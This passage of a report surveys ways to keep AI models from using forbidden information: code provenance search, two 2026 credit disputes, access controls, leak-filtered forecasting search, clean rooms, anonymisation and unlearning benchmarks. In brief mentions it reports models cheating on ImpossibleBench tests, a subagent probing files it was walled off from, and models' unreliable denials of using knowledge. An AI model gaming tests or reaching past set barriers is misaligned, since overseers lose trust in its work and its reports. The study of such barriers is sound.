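None of the agents tried to install any software. Green and colleagues conclude that they could have disconnected the network entirely, which would have been more reliable than an instruction followed by an audit.

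### Tracing code to its sources

To find out what a model could have learned in training, an auditor has to search the training data. Comparing a piece of code with billions of files one at a time would take too long. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches in two stages.

In the first stage, a small model converts the generated code into a list of 1,024 numbers. The system has already converted every file in the collection in the same way, and it retrieves the 100 files whose lists are most similar. An index lets it find them without examining every file.

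The second stage compares the code itself, using a method called Winnowing that universities already use to detect plagiarism. It removes comments and spaces, converts every run of five characters into a number, and keeps the smallest number from each group of four consecutive ones. The numbers it keeps are the code's fingerprints. Two pieces of code that share eight characters in a row will always share at least one fingerprint. The system ranks the 100 candidates by

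fingerprints in both / fingerprints in either

If two files have 40 and 50 different fingerprints and share 30, their score is 30/60, or 0.5.

Gurioli and colleagues tested the system on a collection of 100,000 code snippets. They took fragments of known files, replaced some of the names with random text, and measured how high the system ranked the original file. With fragments of 30 tokens, the system did about as well as Winnowing alone. With fragments of 60 tokens or more, it did up to 5.4% better. Its search time should also grow much more slowly as the collection gets bigger.

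The system looks for exact copies and copies with changed names. Gurioli and colleagues left out more thoroughly rewritten code because it might transform one source or generalise from many, so there is no single right answer to find. This excludes most of what people argued about in the chardet case.

They also say that a match doesn't establish that the model memorised the source. The search requires access to the training data. Gurioli and colleagues used an open collection, but an outsider can't search the private data behind a leading commercial model.

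### Buckmaster and OpenAI

Two disputes in 2026 show how little outsiders can establish without a laboratory's records. The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the equations can "blow up", meaning the speed of a fluid becomes infinite at some point. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

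Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had made significant unpublished progress on the same problem. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning that the two mathematicians had used a specific method to solve a related one. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Buckmaster is also concerned that private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, played a role.

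OpenAI denies this. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI says it started work on 1 September because of rumours that someone had solved two famous problems, and realised only later that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not accessed the mathematicians' private data. At first, OpenAI added that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Live Science, it has also said that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That statement doesn't cover any relevant work he might have shared earlier.

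A computer has checked the proof, but that shows only that it is correct, not where its ideas came from. The mathematicians' work could have reached the model in different ways, and each would need different evidence:

- **Through training.** OpenAI would have to show what data from Codex it used to train this model, and when. An auditor could then search that data for the unpublished drafts.
- **Through its staff.** The evidence would be the agents' prompts and the staff's messages from before and during the search, with dates. A single sentence naming the method could have saved the agents a great deal of work.

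OpenAI could also repeat the search using a version of the model from before any of the mathematicians' data could have reached it, with a prompt that doesn't mention a method. If that version found the same approach, the private work wasn't necessary, but OpenAI could still have used it.

OpenAI says a rumour led it to attempt the problem, so some outside information did matter. Knowing that someone may have solved a problem makes it more reasonable to spend a lot of computing power on it. Hearing a rumour is very different from having the method, but without it OpenAI might not have produced the proof that month.

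### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic

The other dispute began on 23 September, when Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data and found a new system in viruses that infect bacteria. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explains that the system combines a known enzyme, a neighbouring gene and a long series of repeats that resemble part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Nobody knows what the system does. The agents started from over 200,000 enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

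Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. Recul recounts that he told CNN in October, "It is essentially the same finding." The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers say they had studied these structures since 2022. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the systems in a private Claude account.

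Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied more on human guidance and existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic says people supplied only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. It told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Mestre is going to stop using Claude anyway.

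The parties disagree even about whether the two findings are the same. Independent biologists could settle that by comparing dated copies of Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's paper. If the findings match, the dates would show who made the finding first, but not whether Anthropic's agents benefited from the drafts.

To check Anthropic's denial, an auditor would need the company's training records and the log of who had opened Mestre's account. To test Mestre's preferred explanation, that people did more of the work, the auditor would instead need the initial prompt and the agents' full transcripts, and would look for any hint that directed the agents towards this enzyme or towards repeats. Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out, so they could have written a very well-informed prompt.

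Comparing models would be easier here than in the Navier–Stokes case, because the original search took less than a day. Anthropic could give the same prompt and data to another company's model, or to a version of Claude from before Mestre uploaded his work. If several such models included this system among their top 20, it would be quite plausible that Claude had found it independently. If none did, Claude might still have found it independently, because it might be better at the task.

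In both disputes, the company holds nearly all the evidence. *Kastigar* addressed a similar imbalance by requiring prosecutors to prove that their evidence had an independent source, but no comparable rule has required OpenAI or Anthropic to do the same. Planted text wouldn't help researchers much either. An invented figure in a private draft might reveal that someone had copied the draft, but a model that learned only the idea would be unlikely to repeat the figure.

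### What each method can establish

The table assumes that the auditor can get the necessary records and access.

| Method | Non-access | Non-disclosure | Non-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an ignorant system | Can't show it | Shows whether the information makes a statement more common | Measures the average effect, within a margin of error |
| Planted answers | Reveal a breach if the planted answer turns up | Reveal a breach if the planted answer turns up | Measure the use of the planted answer only |
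| The model's own report | Reveals breaches that the model admits | Adds nothing to reading the output | Weak evidence, especially if the model denies use |
| Reasoning trace | Reveals some breaches | Reveals information stated in the trace | Reveals open use but can't rule out hidden use |
| Internal activity | Suggests that the model has the information | Can't show it | Suggests use, more strongly if an edit changes the answer |
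| Access logs | Best evidence, if complete | Show it only if they include the output | Show it only if the model had no other source |
| Search of training data | Shows whether the model could have learned the information | Finds copied passages | Shows it only if the information was in neither the training data nor the context |

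## What can be done besides telling the model?

An auditor can be most confident that a model didn't use a piece of information if the model never had it. The alternatives to an instruction all try to achieve this by keeping the information out of the model's context or its weights. Keeping it out of the context is easy and sometimes takes only minutes to set up. Changing what a model has learned is much harder, and the most thorough way to do it is to train a new model without the information.

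### Blocking access

A developer can run an agent under a user account that has no permission to open certain files, or in a container, an isolated environment holding only the files copied into it. The container is usually safer because a file the developer forgets about stays out of it, while an agent under a restricted account could still read that file. Old versions are easy to forget. Deleting a file from a project folder leaves it in Git's history, where an agent can recover it with one command.

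These barriers have almost no drawbacks, and they can work where an instruction doesn't. Blanchard's subagent stopped trying to list the old chardet files once he had moved the new repository away from them. The drawbacks are greater when an agent needs part of what the developer hides. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models also did worse on the ordinary problems.

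Web search is harder to restrict, because nobody can list in advance every page that gives something away. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web before making a forecast, and tested it on past questions from October and November 2025. Four layers of filtering were meant to hide what happened next:

1. The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
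2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each result and drops any that contain later information, since a page can keep its old date after someone updates it.
3. Data tools stop at the forecast date. For example, the agent gets share prices up to that day and an old version of a Wikipedia article.
4. The system blocks any web address that appears in the question or its rules, because that page may now show the answer.

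Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from a different company, then reviewed 2,272 search results from the October questions. The table compares its verdicts with Gemini's decisions.

| | Gemini kept it | Gemini dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok found no leak | 1,354 | 577 |
| Grok found a leak | 21 | 320 |

Grok classified 15% of the search results as containing later information, even though the search engine had filtered them by date. Gemini filtered out 94% of those, so only 1.5% of the results the forecasting agent received were leaks. But the agent received about 18 results per question, and at least one leak got through on 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web. Murphy didn't measure how much those leaks changed the forecasts.

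The filter also threw away 30% of the results that Grok labeled clean. For example, it dropped a page about Dijon's usual weather because the page mentioned June 2025. Grok made mistakes too, and no person checked all of its labels, so these rates are all approximate. Testing the system on 400 questions, with five attempts at each, cost about $250.

None of these filters affects what a model learned in training. Murphy therefore used only models with stated cutoffs before the forecast dates, but acknowledged that a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model learned nothing about later events.

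### Ethical walls in law firms' AI tools

An AI assistant that searches all of a law firm's files can defeat an ethical wall. A lawyer screened from a case could ask a general question and get an answer drawn from that case's documents, perhaps without realising it.

The firm can prevent this by making the assistant search with the permissions of the person asking. The document system already records who may open each client's files. If the assistant checks that record before retrieving anything, forbidden files never enter the context, and the model doesn't need to be told to ignore them. Most of the work is in keeping the permissions accurate, because the assistant will find any document saved in the wrong place.

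The assistant's writing also needs protection. Suppose a lawyer on the case asks for a summary and saves it in a folder that the whole firm can read. People outside the wall can then read the summary, even though they can't open the original. Brewer and Nash's rule against writing to other companies' files addresses this problem. A firm could apply a milder version by giving every summary and saved memory the same restrictions as the documents it draws on.

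Training a shared model on the firm's documents would be a mistake, because everyone who uses the model uses the same weights, and the firm can't set permissions on part of them. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often walls in these tools leak.

### Dividing the work between two sessions

Developers can set up a clean room with two sessions of a model. One session reads the old program and writes a specification. The other starts with an empty context and a workspace that contains only the specification and some tests, then writes the new program. For a library like chardet, the specification could list the functions that other programs call, the encodings to detect, and sample files with their correct encodings.

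The session that reads the old program must still follow an information-barrier instruction, because it has to keep the old code out of the specification. But this mainly means not disclosing the code, and a person or a program can search a few pages for copied code. Other influences are harder to catch. If the specification describes the old program's components one by one, the new program will probably have the same components. Someone also has to check later messages, because when a test fails and the new session asks why, the answer may explain how the old program handles that case.

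In Christian and Mazor's experiment on race and gender, answers from a fresh copy of the model helped more than any instruction. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment on software, so it isn't known how much a two-session rewrite differs from an ordinary one.

A new session has an empty context, but it runs on the same weights. Claude described much of chardet's design from memory, and a new session could do so again. A human clean room works because the two teams have read different things, whereas two sessions of one model have had the same training. Using another company's model for the second session helps only if that model didn't train on the old program, and it probably did if the program is a popular open-source library. The method works much better for private code and code written after the model's training cutoff.

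It also requires a detailed specification. If the specification leaves out too much, the model may fill the gaps from memory, which could lead to more copying. Claude Opus 5 may have done this when it had only the abstract of the ProteinMPNN paper. Writing and checking the specification probably takes most of the effort, since a second session is easy to run.

### Hiding names and dates

Removing identifying details from the prompt can sometimes keep a model from using what it learned in training. If the prompt says "Company A" instead of "Intel" and gives no date, the model still has Intel's share price in its weights but may not connect it with the question.

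This works only if the model can't recognise the case, and names are difficult to remove completely. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used a program to find and replace names in a large collection of text. They checked 50 documents by hand and estimated that it had found about 87% of the mentions. If the program misses each mention independently with a probability of 13%, a document with ten mentions has a

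1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

chance of keeping at least one, and one may be enough to identify the case. The real risk is probably lower, because Cohen and colleagues think the program mostly missed rare names, and a model is likely to know less about those.

A description can identify someone as well as a name can. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. In Karvonen and Marks's study, the college alumni groups listed on résumés similarly revealed race without a name.

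A model can identify a date from numbers in the prompt. Eliseev and Seleznev's prompts gave the real growth, inflation and interest rate for a particular month. There are only 300 months in 25 years, but if each of these figures could plausibly take 20 values, there would be 8,000 combinations, so many months will have a unique combination. Rounding the figures would make them harder to recognise, but would also remove information that the model needs for its forecast.

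How often a model recognises a disguised case depends on the case, so developers have to test the model on their own material. They can ask it to pick the real company or month from a list and compare its score with chance. Asking the model whether it recognises the case isn't enough, because models' denials are unreliable.

Removing names can also discard knowledge that the model was allowed to use. A forecaster in 2005 would have known what Intel made and who its competitors were, but a model that sees only "Company A" cannot use that knowledge.

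### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds particular knowledge. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a text less probable rather than more probable. Other methods train the model to refuse questions about the subject, or to prefer a different answer.

Researchers often test these methods on RWKU, a benchmark in which the model must forget what it knows about 100 famous people. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), it includes nine kinds of question designed to draw out remaining knowledge, such as role-play and questions in other languages. It also includes questions about related facts the model should still know.

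Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, compared unlearning with a plain instruction on ten of these people, including Stephen King, Confucius and Warren Buffett. The instruction named all ten. One version told the model to "Feign Complete Ignorance", and another gave it a fixed sentence to reply with. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much of the right answers' wording appeared in the models' replies. The standard methods are gradient ascent and two that train a model on refusals or preferred answers.

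| Model | Unchanged | With the instruction | After standard unlearning | After Cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 50.0 | 1.5 | 48.9 to 51.0 | 8.3 to 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.1 | 2.9 | 53.6 to 72.8 | 31.1 to 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.7 | 0.5 | 43.8 to 49.2 | 0.7 to 1.8 |

The instruction did far better than the standard methods, most of which changed almost nothing. Cortex, the researchers' own method, trains the model to give the same answers without the instruction as it gave with it. Cortex came close to the instruction's result on one model, but it did more damage to related knowledge. GPT-OSS-20B initially scored 50.0 on basic questions about related facts. It scored 47.3 with the instruction, and 27.9 and 35.8 after the two versions of Cortex. The instruction also damaged related knowledge in Qwen2.5-14B, whose score on these questions fell from 76.8 to 59.4.

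This success is limited to non-disclosure. The instruction required GPT-OSS-20B to work out the answer, check it against the list of forbidden people, and withhold any match. A model that follows this instruction uses the forbidden knowledge every time it refuses. Without knowledge of Stephen King, for example, it couldn't identify which questions about horror novels to refuse.

RWKU scores don't show whether a model answers in general terms or refuses nearly everything. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) trained models to forget in four ways, which produced both behaviors, and all four improved the score. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a low score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

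Their result is also close to a best case for instructions, because they wrote the prompts by hand and adapted them to each model to get a large effect. In *CAP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler prompt reduced GPT-4.1's score on RWKU questions only from 87.6 to 69.8. They then trained a small model to write a different prompt for each question, which reduced the score to 7.5 without changing GPT-4.1 itself. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the simple prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 88.8% to 85.0%, and the trained prompts lowered it to 35.9%. The two studies scored answers differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the wording of the instruction clearly matters a lot.

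### Forgetting that lasts

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used a stricter test. They asked each question in many ways and counted the fact as forgotten only if the model never gave the right answer. By this standard, the small model Phi-3 Mini originally knew 78.6% of the answers to RWKU's direct questions. It still knew 67.9% with a prompting method and 6.1% after the researchers' own unlearning method, JensUn. Unlearning therefore worked better than prompting, the reverse of the *Cortex* result, although the model was smaller and the prompt may have been weaker.

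JensUn minimises

λ₁ D(model's answer, "No idea") + λ₂ D(new model's answer, original model's answer)

where the first term covers the facts to forget, the second covers facts to keep, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative importance. D is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that can't exceed a fixed limit. Gradient ascent has no such limit, so it can go on making a text less probable until the model stops working. In an experiment in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), it reduced a model's recall from 39.7% to 1.6%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 13 to 976.

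Knowledge can come back after unlearning. Singh and colleagues made a model forget facts about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the eruption of Krakatoa, and then trained it further on unrelated material. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly in at least one wording. The original model's share was 76%.

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training |
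|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on facts to keep | 2% | 51% |
| Training towards a refusal, without a limit on D | 1% | 40% |
| RMU, which alters the model's internal representations | 12% | 14% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% |

The unrelated material couldn't have taught the model about Krakatoa, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights after the first two methods. Companies often train models further after release, and could accidentally restore removed knowledge.

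JensUn held up much better. Further training on the facts the model was supposed to keep brought its score back up to 23%, or to 3% if the researchers had run the unlearning for twice as long. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. JensUn also trains the model to say "No idea", much as Takashiro and colleagues trained theirs to say "forgot". These tests measure whether a model can still state a fact, not whether the fact still affects a forecast or the design of a program.

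### Training only on older text

A model trained only on text from before 2015 has no information about 2016, except any that came from misdated text. Several groups have built such models. Murphy mentions an extreme example, Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, but considers it too small and too poor at reasoning to forecast reliably.

Qian and colleagues tested 11 models with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022 on FinDendro's economic facts. The models came from three families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. With only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they had trouble with multiple-choice questions and often picked the first option regardless of the question, so the researchers looked at which value each model gave the highest probability.

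The models got between 25% and 30% right both before and after their cutoffs, and guessing gets about 27%. The largest difference between the two periods, four percentage points for DatedGPT, was not statistically significant. A model that knows nothing about the years after its cutoff should score at chance on them, but these models also scored at chance on the years they had read about, so the test can't show that their ignorance begins at the cutoff. They are also of little use for comparison with GPT-5, because they lack much of what GPT-5 legitimately knows about earlier years.

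A larger model would be more useful, but the developer would have to train a new one from scratch for each cutoff date. Current models also get part of their ability from recent text, and a model limited to the text available in 2014 would have much less to learn from.

### Training on text without names

Cohen and colleagues removed names from training text instead of limiting its dates. They replaced each name with a label, such as PERSON184, that stays the same throughout a document. They then trained models on this text and, for comparison, otherwise identical models on the original. When people use one of the "knowledgeless" models, a program replaces the names in their question and restores them in the answer.

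Without a source to read, these models answered factual questions at close to chance. Given relevant text, they usually did better than ordinary models. In one test, a program searched Wikipedia for passages that might answer real questions people had asked. The model trained without names answered 44.9% correctly, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model, and declined to answer 19% of the time, compared with 11%. A model that knows few facts seems to rely more on what it reads, which is usually what someone who forbids outside knowledge wants.

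However, all these models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers gave each of them extra training for the tests. The method also removes only knowledge tied to names. Dates and numbers stay in the text, so a model could still learn that markets fell in 2008. It could also learn a programming technique without the name of the program that used it, so the method would probably not help much in a case like chardet. And because it removes nearly all knowledge about named people, places and companies, it is poorly suited to making a model ignore just one of them.

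### Data sources that can be switched off

FlexOlmo, a design that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, lets an operator leave out individual sources of training data. It is a mixture of experts, a model made of several modules and a router that sets how much each one contributes. Each organisation trains a module on its own data, alongside a fixed module trained on public text so that the modules will fit together. If a publisher wants its articles left out of a particular task, the operator can run the model without that publisher's module and doesn't have to retrain anything.

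This takes planning, because someone has to put the data in a separate module before training. It also removes only information that the other modules don't contain. If the public text includes summaries of the publisher's articles, the model can still use information from those articles.

The design has a large advantage over the other methods for testing an instruction, though. A researcher can run the model with a module and tell it to ignore the module's knowledge, then run the same model without the module and compare the answers. This is close to the comparison in the definition of non-use, and it requires only running the model twice.
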